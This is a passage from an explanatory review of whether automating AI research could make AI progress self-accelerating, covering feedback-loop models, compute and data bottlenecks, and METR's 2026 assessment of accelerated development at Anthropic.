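Total research effort also depends on computing power, not only on each person's output. If salaries are a third of the cost of research, as in an estimate from the first section, and this share stays fixed, a fourfold gain in output per person raises research effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). That is about 3% per ECI point, which lowers the loop strength to 0.19.

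But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe *s* is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

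They also suggest a way to estimate *s* from spending. Older research implies that one ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the same AI. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of a company's research spending goes on running AI. If the true figure is 35%, that share would have to be about half to reach the 15% threshold, and if it is 16%, even spending the whole budget on running AI would fall just short. No company publishes this share, so the uncertainty could narrow a lot if OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed theirs.

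The two studies treat computing power differently, so combining their numbers is risky. Forethought lowers *r* to allow for fixed computing power. Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort, so in their model a shortage lowers *s*. Using Forethought's lower range for *r* and also reducing *s* for the same reason would count the shortage twice.

### Adding chips and revenue

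The calculations so far treat computing power as fixed. If AI also improves chips, the same budget buys enough computing power to run more AI labour, and the software and hardware loops may accelerate together even if each is too weak to do so alone.

Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and *r* is 0.6 for each. A 10% increase in AI labour makes software 6% more efficient and chips 6% better. Neither gain alone would match the 10% increase that produced it. But AI labour depends on both, so together they increase it by about 12%, and the next round starts from that larger increase.

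Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use this rule of adding the values of *r* in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). They call the paper a rough research note, and their probabilities leave out regulation and other human limits on the pace of progress.

| Loop | Their view of *r* | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
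| Software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

Their estimate for chip technology starts from data suggesting an *r* of about 5. They cut it to 3 because human thinking is only part of what goes into chip research, then doubled it to 6 because more computing power also lets developers train more capable models. They lowered it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and then a little further because some experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits. As with Forethought's estimate for software, the result depends as much on the adjustments as on the data.

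For chip production, they reason that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots would then push *r* above one, unless raw materials became much harder to extract. This argument applies to a fully automated industry, which does not yet exist.

The values of *r* don't measure a loop's speed. Chip production is the strongest loop in the table but also the slowest, because factories take years to build.

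Revenue creates another loop. A more capable model earns more money, which the developer can spend on more computing power and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening at individual AI companies, though the effect on the wider economy is still small. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

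They have not estimated the strength of the revenue loop, but their formula can be used to work out roughly what would be needed. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the rest must contribute 0.44. Suppose the company spends extra revenue only on computing power for training, and that this spending grows in proportion to revenue. Since *c* is 6.5, each ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 7% (0.44/6.5). If the money also paid for experiments and running AI researchers, a smaller rise would be enough.

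AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but nobody has separated the effect of better models from that of more customers adopting existing ones. Investors have also paid for much of the spending, so a company's budget can grow long before its revenue does. A single company can usually buy more chips at the going price, but the whole industry would push the price up if it tried to.

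*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory of feedback loops that run through several fields of research and through the economy. In its simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this, provided that automation spreads to them quickly enough. The six years start when software research is fully automated, not in 2026. The more useful finding is that a small amount of automation outside software can matter, because the loops reinforce each other.

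### Several companies in one loop

AI companies also improve each other's models by publishing research, hiring each other's staff, sharing open-source software and sometimes using the same AI tools. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models these exchanges with a reproduction number, which is how much further improvement each improvement leads to in the next development cycle, after allowing for research getting harder. It plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

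Suppose two companies each make an improvement of size 1, and each improvement leads to further improvements of 0.7 at the same company and 0.4 at the other. If the companies shared nothing, the gains would shrink from 1 to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34. When they share, each company gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next cycle, then 1.21, and the gains keep growing. Both companies could correctly measure their own loop at 0.7 and conclude that progress wouldn't accelerate, even though the industry as a whole was above the threshold.

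The 0.56 calculated for 2026 combines a fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic with growth rates for algorithms and computing power from the wider industry, so it does not measure either case exactly.

Burtsev's model also separates what AI could contribute to research from what reaches the next AI model. Some of the potential gain is lost because nobody reviews the AI's code in time or there is no computing power to test its ideas. If an improvement could lead to 1.2 further improvements but only 70% of that gain reaches the next model, the reproduction number is 0.84. If the company reviews and tests the work more efficiently, so that 90% gets there, the number rises to 1.08, crossing the threshold of one even though the AI is no more capable. The number can also exceed one with people still involved, as long as they process the AI's work efficiently.

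In the basic version of the model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up development but doesn't change the reproduction number, because research also reaches the harder problems sooner. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that a feedback loop is sustaining itself.

### Delays

An improvement only strengthens research once it is part of a model that researchers can use. Burtsev calls the time this takes the delay, and it limits how fast a loop can accelerate progress. With a reproduction number *N* above one and a delay τ, the extra progress that grows out of an early improvement can increase at a rate of at most

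ln(*N*)/τ.

More researchers and chips bring a company closer to this limit but not past it. If *N* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the extra progress takes at least 10 months to double. Halving the delay cuts the minimum doubling time to about 5 months. If *N* is only 1.1 and the delay is six months, doubling takes at least 44 months. A company could therefore cross the threshold and notice nothing unusual for years, unless the reproduction number kept rising.

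Ord reaches a related conclusion about growth to infinity. The equation assumes that AI puts each tiny improvement to use immediately, which becomes unrealistic once doublings are very short. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.25, the eleventh doubling takes only three months, but according to Forethought, training one of the most powerful models can take several months.

If every generation of AI takes a fixed time to build and brings a finite gain, efficiency cannot become infinite in finite time, because only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Ord shows that growth could still be faster than exponential. For example, if three successive three-month generations improved efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold, the total gain after nine months would be 128-fold.

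Growth could become infinite only if the time per generation shrank rapidly towards zero. Forethought considers very short training runs possible. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Developers could also rely more on improvements that need little or no training, such as better harnesses. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time. The gains could be very large by then, because his argument rules out infinite growth under a fixed delay but does not limit how capable AI could become.

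## What could hold the loop back

A loop that accelerates at first may not keep accelerating. It can weaken if research runs short of something AI does not supply, or if AI uses up the improvements it can find. Some of these obstacles would stop self-sustaining acceleration, while others would only slow it or limit what it achieves.

### Experiments need computing power

Automating research would supply far more labour without supplying more chips. The automated researchers would also run on chips, so they would compete with experiments for computing power.

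Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month. If nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, having ten times as many researchers will hardly speed up progress, because they can still test only 100 ideas. Labour and computing power are then complements. If the extra researchers can predict which ideas will fail, they can fill the 100 tests with better ones. Labour then partly replaces computing power, making the two closer to substitutes.

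Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per employee, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much total research effort grows when only labour grows, assuming labour and computing start out equally important.

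| Increase in AI labour | σ = 2 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 6-fold | 2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 266-fold | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32-fold | 2-fold |

The middle column matches a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in which an unlimited supply of AI researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. So in this model, a σ below one rules out endless acceleration but can still allow a very large speed-up.

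In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They used 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price between 2014 and 2024.

Their first version counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. Their second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes the inputs almost perfect complements.

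The versions give different results because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. If the price of computation falls 10-fold while the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 10 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the input is computation, that looks like a switch to something that had become cheaper, but if the input is full-size experiments, companies were spending more on something that had become more expensive.

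The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. It conflicts with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for Chinese companies. Using the wrong ratio would not change σ if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of possible full-size experiments never changed. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

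*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the case in between, where σ is exactly one. Extra labour then helps only in proportion to its share of research spending. The paper puts computing's share at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour and so divides the effective return to research by three. All its central estimates of the return then fall below one, so the loop would not sustain itself.

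One reply is that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the computing power predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion. For that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

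Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments. This helps if researchers can learn enough from models of a fixed capability, but less if they always need to experiment near the frontier, because the same algorithms also make frontier models more capable.

Choosing experiments better could also save computing power. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that a better thinker needs fewer tests if earlier results give clues about where to look next, but that thinking cannot replace testing if good ideas are scattered at random. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model needed less than half the experts' computing time, which suggests that earlier results do give such clues in AI research, at least in problems with a clear score.

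### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments are a poor guide to an algorithm's value if its main benefit appears only in large training runs. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a small run, and its advantage doubles each time computing power grows tenfold. With 1,000 times as much computing power, it is 16 times as efficient as the old one. An observer would see rapid algorithmic progress as training runs grew, even though nobody had invented anything since the first run.

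Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that much past progress was of this kind. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern techniques from a small model, trained it again, and measured how much more computation it needed. The gains they measured, combined with other researchers' estimates for techniques they did not test, came to less than 100-fold at small scale.

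They then compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. When they extended the trend to the computing power of 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. All the improvements they could account for came to a 3,360-fold gain, and these two made up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

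The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable weights, so the extrapolation is long and small errors in the trend would change the result a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had found that changes of this kind contributed very little. That finding came from fitting equations to published results, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained models under controlled conditions. Neither study covers the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since.

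Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computation. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the developer then doubles *T* to 20, capability jumps to 400, because the better algorithms were waiting for more computation. In a world like this, a loop that improved only software would stop once it had made full use of the existing chips.

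Cunningham and colleagues also suggest in reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that worked with a fixed amount of computing power. If chips became scarce, people and AI could search for such methods, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly separates the question that past data can answer from the more relevant question of how far algorithms could progress with total computing power held constant. Past data offer little evidence on that question because computing power kept growing.

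### Progress from better data

Forecasters often credit better algorithms with any progress that extra computing power does not explain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that much of this progress came from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge credits to its training data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Millidge based the argument on experience rather than measurements, and proposed testing it by training old and new kinds of model on both old and new data, with the same amount of computation.

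Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public model-building method and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

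These training runs were small, and the tests were mostly fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text as well. They also think model research may have contributed most by making very large training runs possible, an effect their experiment could not measure.

If data drive progress, a shortage of data could slow the loop. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and researchers can gain only a limited amount by selecting from a fixed archive. Developers can also buy new data. Millidge describes companies paying doctors and other experts to write problems and worked solutions, but covering all human skills this way would be very slow and expensive.

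AI may be able to do much of this work. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Patel and Han, suggests that automated researchers could improve a data collection by trying different selections and comparing the resulting models. Cunningham and colleagues expect data for post-training to be easier to expand than web text, partly because AI could help build the environments in which models practise. The need for data would therefore stop the loop only if further progress required information that AI could neither generate nor check, such as the results of slow physical experiments.

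### Easy improvements run out

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), METR's comparison with picking apples becomes an equation. If *b* is the share of possible improvements within an agent's reach, and people can reach them all, the share that nobody has found yet is

*b* × e^(−*h*−*a*) + (1 − *b*) × e^(−*h*).

Here *h* and *a* are the search efforts of people and agents, each equal to the money spent multiplied by how quickly that spending yields improvements. The agents' effort appears only in the first term, so increasing it cannot reduce the second.

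Suppose an agent can reach half the improvements and finds them five times as fast as a person for the same money:

| Money spent (in units) | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 32% |
| 2 | 33% | 43% |
| 3 | 45% | 48% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% |

With these numbers, a developer does best by spending about 1.4 units on agents and everything after that on people. The agents give the project a head start, but people then find the same proportion of the remaining improvements per unit of money as they would have without agents. Each new AI model brings a jump in progress instead of speeding it up permanently. The models in the previous section don't capture this because they describe the state of technology with a single number, which can be the same for a project with easy improvements left and one without any.

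The evidence from early 2026 fits this picture fairly well. Cunningham and Shetty describe a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. It kept about 20, which together gave an 11% improvement, but most were small adjustments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a new human-invented optimiser called Muon cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements by AI systems each cut training time by about 1%.

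Agents have improved since then, and more capable agents can find harder improvements. The loop can still sustain itself if each model can find enough improvements to make the next model's advance larger than the last. In terms of METR's time horizon, Cunningham and Shetty say that each doubling of an agent's horizon would have to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. This depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain, which nobody knows. Their model also leaves out the possibility that human discoveries create new easy improvements for agents. So the objection explains why running more copies of today's agents would soon stop helping, but it does not show that better agents would hit the same limit.

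### Acceleration in a narrow range of skills

Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. The narrow capabilities involve tasks such as coding, where a program can check the results.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 10% in one year, 20% in the next and 40% in the third. If each 1% gain raises broad capability by 0.5% in the first year, 0.25% in the second and 0.125% in the third, broad capability grows by a steady 5% a year. The research loop accelerates without accelerating the rest of the economy. This could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace.

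AI can be weak in many areas without breaking the loop, as long as it has the skills to keep improving itself. The loop could break if further progress needed judgment that AI lacked, such as recognising which hard-to-test idea is worth a large experiment. Progress would then speed up only temporarily, as it does when AI accelerates just one part of training.

Narrow research might also produce broad gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Such a system could acquire skills that its developers had no good way to test.

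### Power, money and local opposition

The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Sustaining that growth takes electricity, chips, buildings and a lot of money. If a company spends $10 billion this year and triples its spending every year, it will spend $810 billion four years from now. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but the economist Basil Halperin argues that productivity may not grow fast enough to support such investment, so developers would eventually "run out of GDP".

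Opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Regulation could also delay the release of new models, which would slow revenue growth and leave less money for chips.

The revenue loop can pay for some of this expansion, but AI companies still depend heavily on investors, who could quickly stop funding them if progress disappoints.

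These limits would not necessarily stop a loop that improves software on existing chips. But if experiments or new algorithms need ever more computing power, the loop could run no faster than companies could make new chips and finance, build and power new data centres.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and should now run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, testing whether methods found in small training runs also work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from data. Different results would support different views:

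| Experiment | Result that supports the loop | Result that supports the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Vary AI labour and computing power separately | More labour alone brings much faster progress | More labour helps little without more computing power |
| Develop methods in small runs and test them in large ones | The best small-scale methods also work best at large scale | Methods that win at large scale look ordinary in small runs |
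| Combine old and new methods with old and new data | Most gains come from methods, or from data that AI can produce | Most gains come from data that only people can supply |

The first experiment needs at least four groups of teams: one with the usual resources, one with more labour, one with more computing power, and one with more of both. Without the last group, a small gain from extra labour could mean either that computing power was the bottleneck or that the teams had run out of good ideas. Repeating the experiment with each new AI model would also test the apple-picking model, by showing whether better agents find improvements that earlier ones missed.

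Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of hiring more people, which would make the experiment much cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, although their answers would be guesses. Testing methods at frontier scale would still be expensive because it requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies could do.

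## How fast development is now and what forecasters expect

For most of 2026, outsiders had to judge the pace of AI development from the figures that companies chose to publish. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This is the best outside evidence so far that AI development has sped up, but Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the information behind that conclusion.

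### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free tokens, which they used mostly for data analysis. METR's list of what the team could see, quoted on the blog thezvi, included the test scores of unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

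The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes three newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

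The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One of those assumptions is how difficulty is distributed across a benchmark's tasks. If a model goes from solving 80% of a benchmark to solving 90%, the index points it gains depend on how much harder the newly solved tasks are than the rest. When METR varied its assumptions, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says almost every version came out at around two, so the lowest and highest values are probably exceptions.

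METR's overall judgment also rests on interviews and unpublished data. Most of the team settled on about twice the old rate, and METR said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Tests of such tasks are becoming less useful. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

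### A steeper trend or a single jump

The dispute over the benchmark scores began before METR's investigation, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a higher figure. Both articles considered whether Anthropic might simply have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large.

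A developer that increases its training compute this sharply gets progress earlier than it otherwise would, but it cannot keep increasing compute at the same rate, so later models should fall back towards the old trend. METR was able to check this with the unreleased models, which made a lasting change seem more plausible than a single jump.

There could still have been a one-time jump as well as a lasting change in pace. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 28 the next year, nearly twice as fast. If 7 of those 28 points came from one unusually large training run, the remaining 21 put the underlying pace at 1.4 times the old one. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord reads METR's data this way and also arrives at about 1.4.

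LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the data quite well. The trend was 1.69 times as steep when dprkay allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect research. The chart is inconclusive because it has few points and wide error bars, but Ord and dprkay both still find an acceleration after allowing for the jump.

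Another objection is that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. (Ord reached the same figure by a different method.) METR considered that Anthropic's earlier pace might have been unusually slow, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist develops the first explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. The best public models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch's index in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The pace has been roughly steady since. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The industry's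 frontier has therefore sped up only once, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models did start improving faster, but AI assistance was not the main reason. The acceleration would also be less likely to be self-reinforcing, because a company can adopt a new training method only once. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test the related worry about catching up. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it instead. Nostalgebraist's explanation should become easier to test now that Anthropic is at the frontier and can no longer gain by copying its competitors.

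### Training compute, staff and AI

METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing every year before October 2025. Growth at a constant rate adds roughly the same number of index points each year, so it cannot make the line steeper. The figures needed to check this are not public. dprkay thinks METR's statement could refer only to the change in slope, so it might not rule out a one-off jump with Mythos.

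With compute ruled out, other inputs would have to account for any acceleration. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing training compute and half from everything else. If the contribution from compute stays the same, the contribution from everything else must triple for total progress to double. METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising because it would probably take a remarkable increase in other inputs, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening.

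METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. One reason to credit AI is that, as Rodriguez notes, the acceleration seems to have started around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but she says they cannot explain why it lasted. METR, however, thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

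The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that the team now tested many more ideas, including some it would once have skipped to save a day or two of programming. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described early signs that this could change soon.

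Other researchers gave more credit to people. Two of the eleven quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, which one called the biggest factor and the other called one of the two biggest. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But it makes METR's 80% figure harder to accept without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's own staff also disagreed about AI's share.

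If METR is right about both the doubling and the 80%, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). In the model from the section on feedback loops, a loop strength of 0.4 would eventually produce the same speedup, since 1/(1 − 0.4) is also about 1.7, and the pace would then stop rising. A loop strength above one could also produce this speedup if the loop had only recently begun to take effect. The doubled pace is therefore not enough to show that the acceleration sustains itself.

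However, there are some hints that the pace was still rising. METR lists evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again as one reason its estimate might be too low. And dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and only later reached 2 times.

METR also looked for the obstacles discussed in the previous section and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if the finding is correct, progress could continue without getting any faster.

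### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted information. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

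Public criticism has therefore concentrated on the AECI chart, which was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris makes this point in reply to Ord. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But it also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. One Anthropic researcher with access to the data preferred a rival explanation, which the public version gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

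METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in its filing for a stock-market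 listing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year.

### Why people speed up more than companies do

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In February, the median estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had been a factor of 2. METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort, by clicking emoji reactions.

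People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR reports that they overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is no guide to how much they help today, but it still gives good reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey for similar reasons, and also criticised its small sample and question framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question used in a later poll and say how long people spent answering it.

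Even when people accurately report how much AI speeds up their work, the figure can overstate how much value AI adds. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median reported gain in speed was 3 times, while the median reported gains in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher can build much faster with AI but that matters little to the project.

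The estimates of value may be too high as well. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey.

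Code output is a more objective measure, but it has a similar problem. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code produced by Anthropic's staff to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

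Even a real gain in each researcher's output does not speed up the whole company by as much, because research also needs computing power. If labour's share of research spending is again fixed at a third, the gains shrink as follows:

| Gain in output per person | Where the figure comes from | Gain in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | 1.2-fold |
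| 4-fold | Anthropic staff, for Mythos Preview | 1.6-fold |
| 12-fold | Anthropic staff, for the best internal model in October | 2.3-fold |

These results are close to other estimates. Todd also thought that Greenblatt's 1.6-fold gain would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress less than twice as fast.

The 12-fold gain in personal productivity in the last row is compatible with METR's figure of a doubled pace at the company, but is not strong evidence for it. Research effort is only one source of progress. Growth in training compute is another, and more productive researchers do not speed it up. The gain in research effort would also be smaller than the table implies if labour and computing power are close complements.

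### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published a different kind of measurement, based on the work their researchers actually give to AI. In September, OpenAI reported its models' monthly success rates on internal tasks of different lengths, and it published a more detailed update in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but the chart covered only one period.

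Naam used these charts to estimate the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some failures probably came from faulty tools or from tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's index and estimated that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

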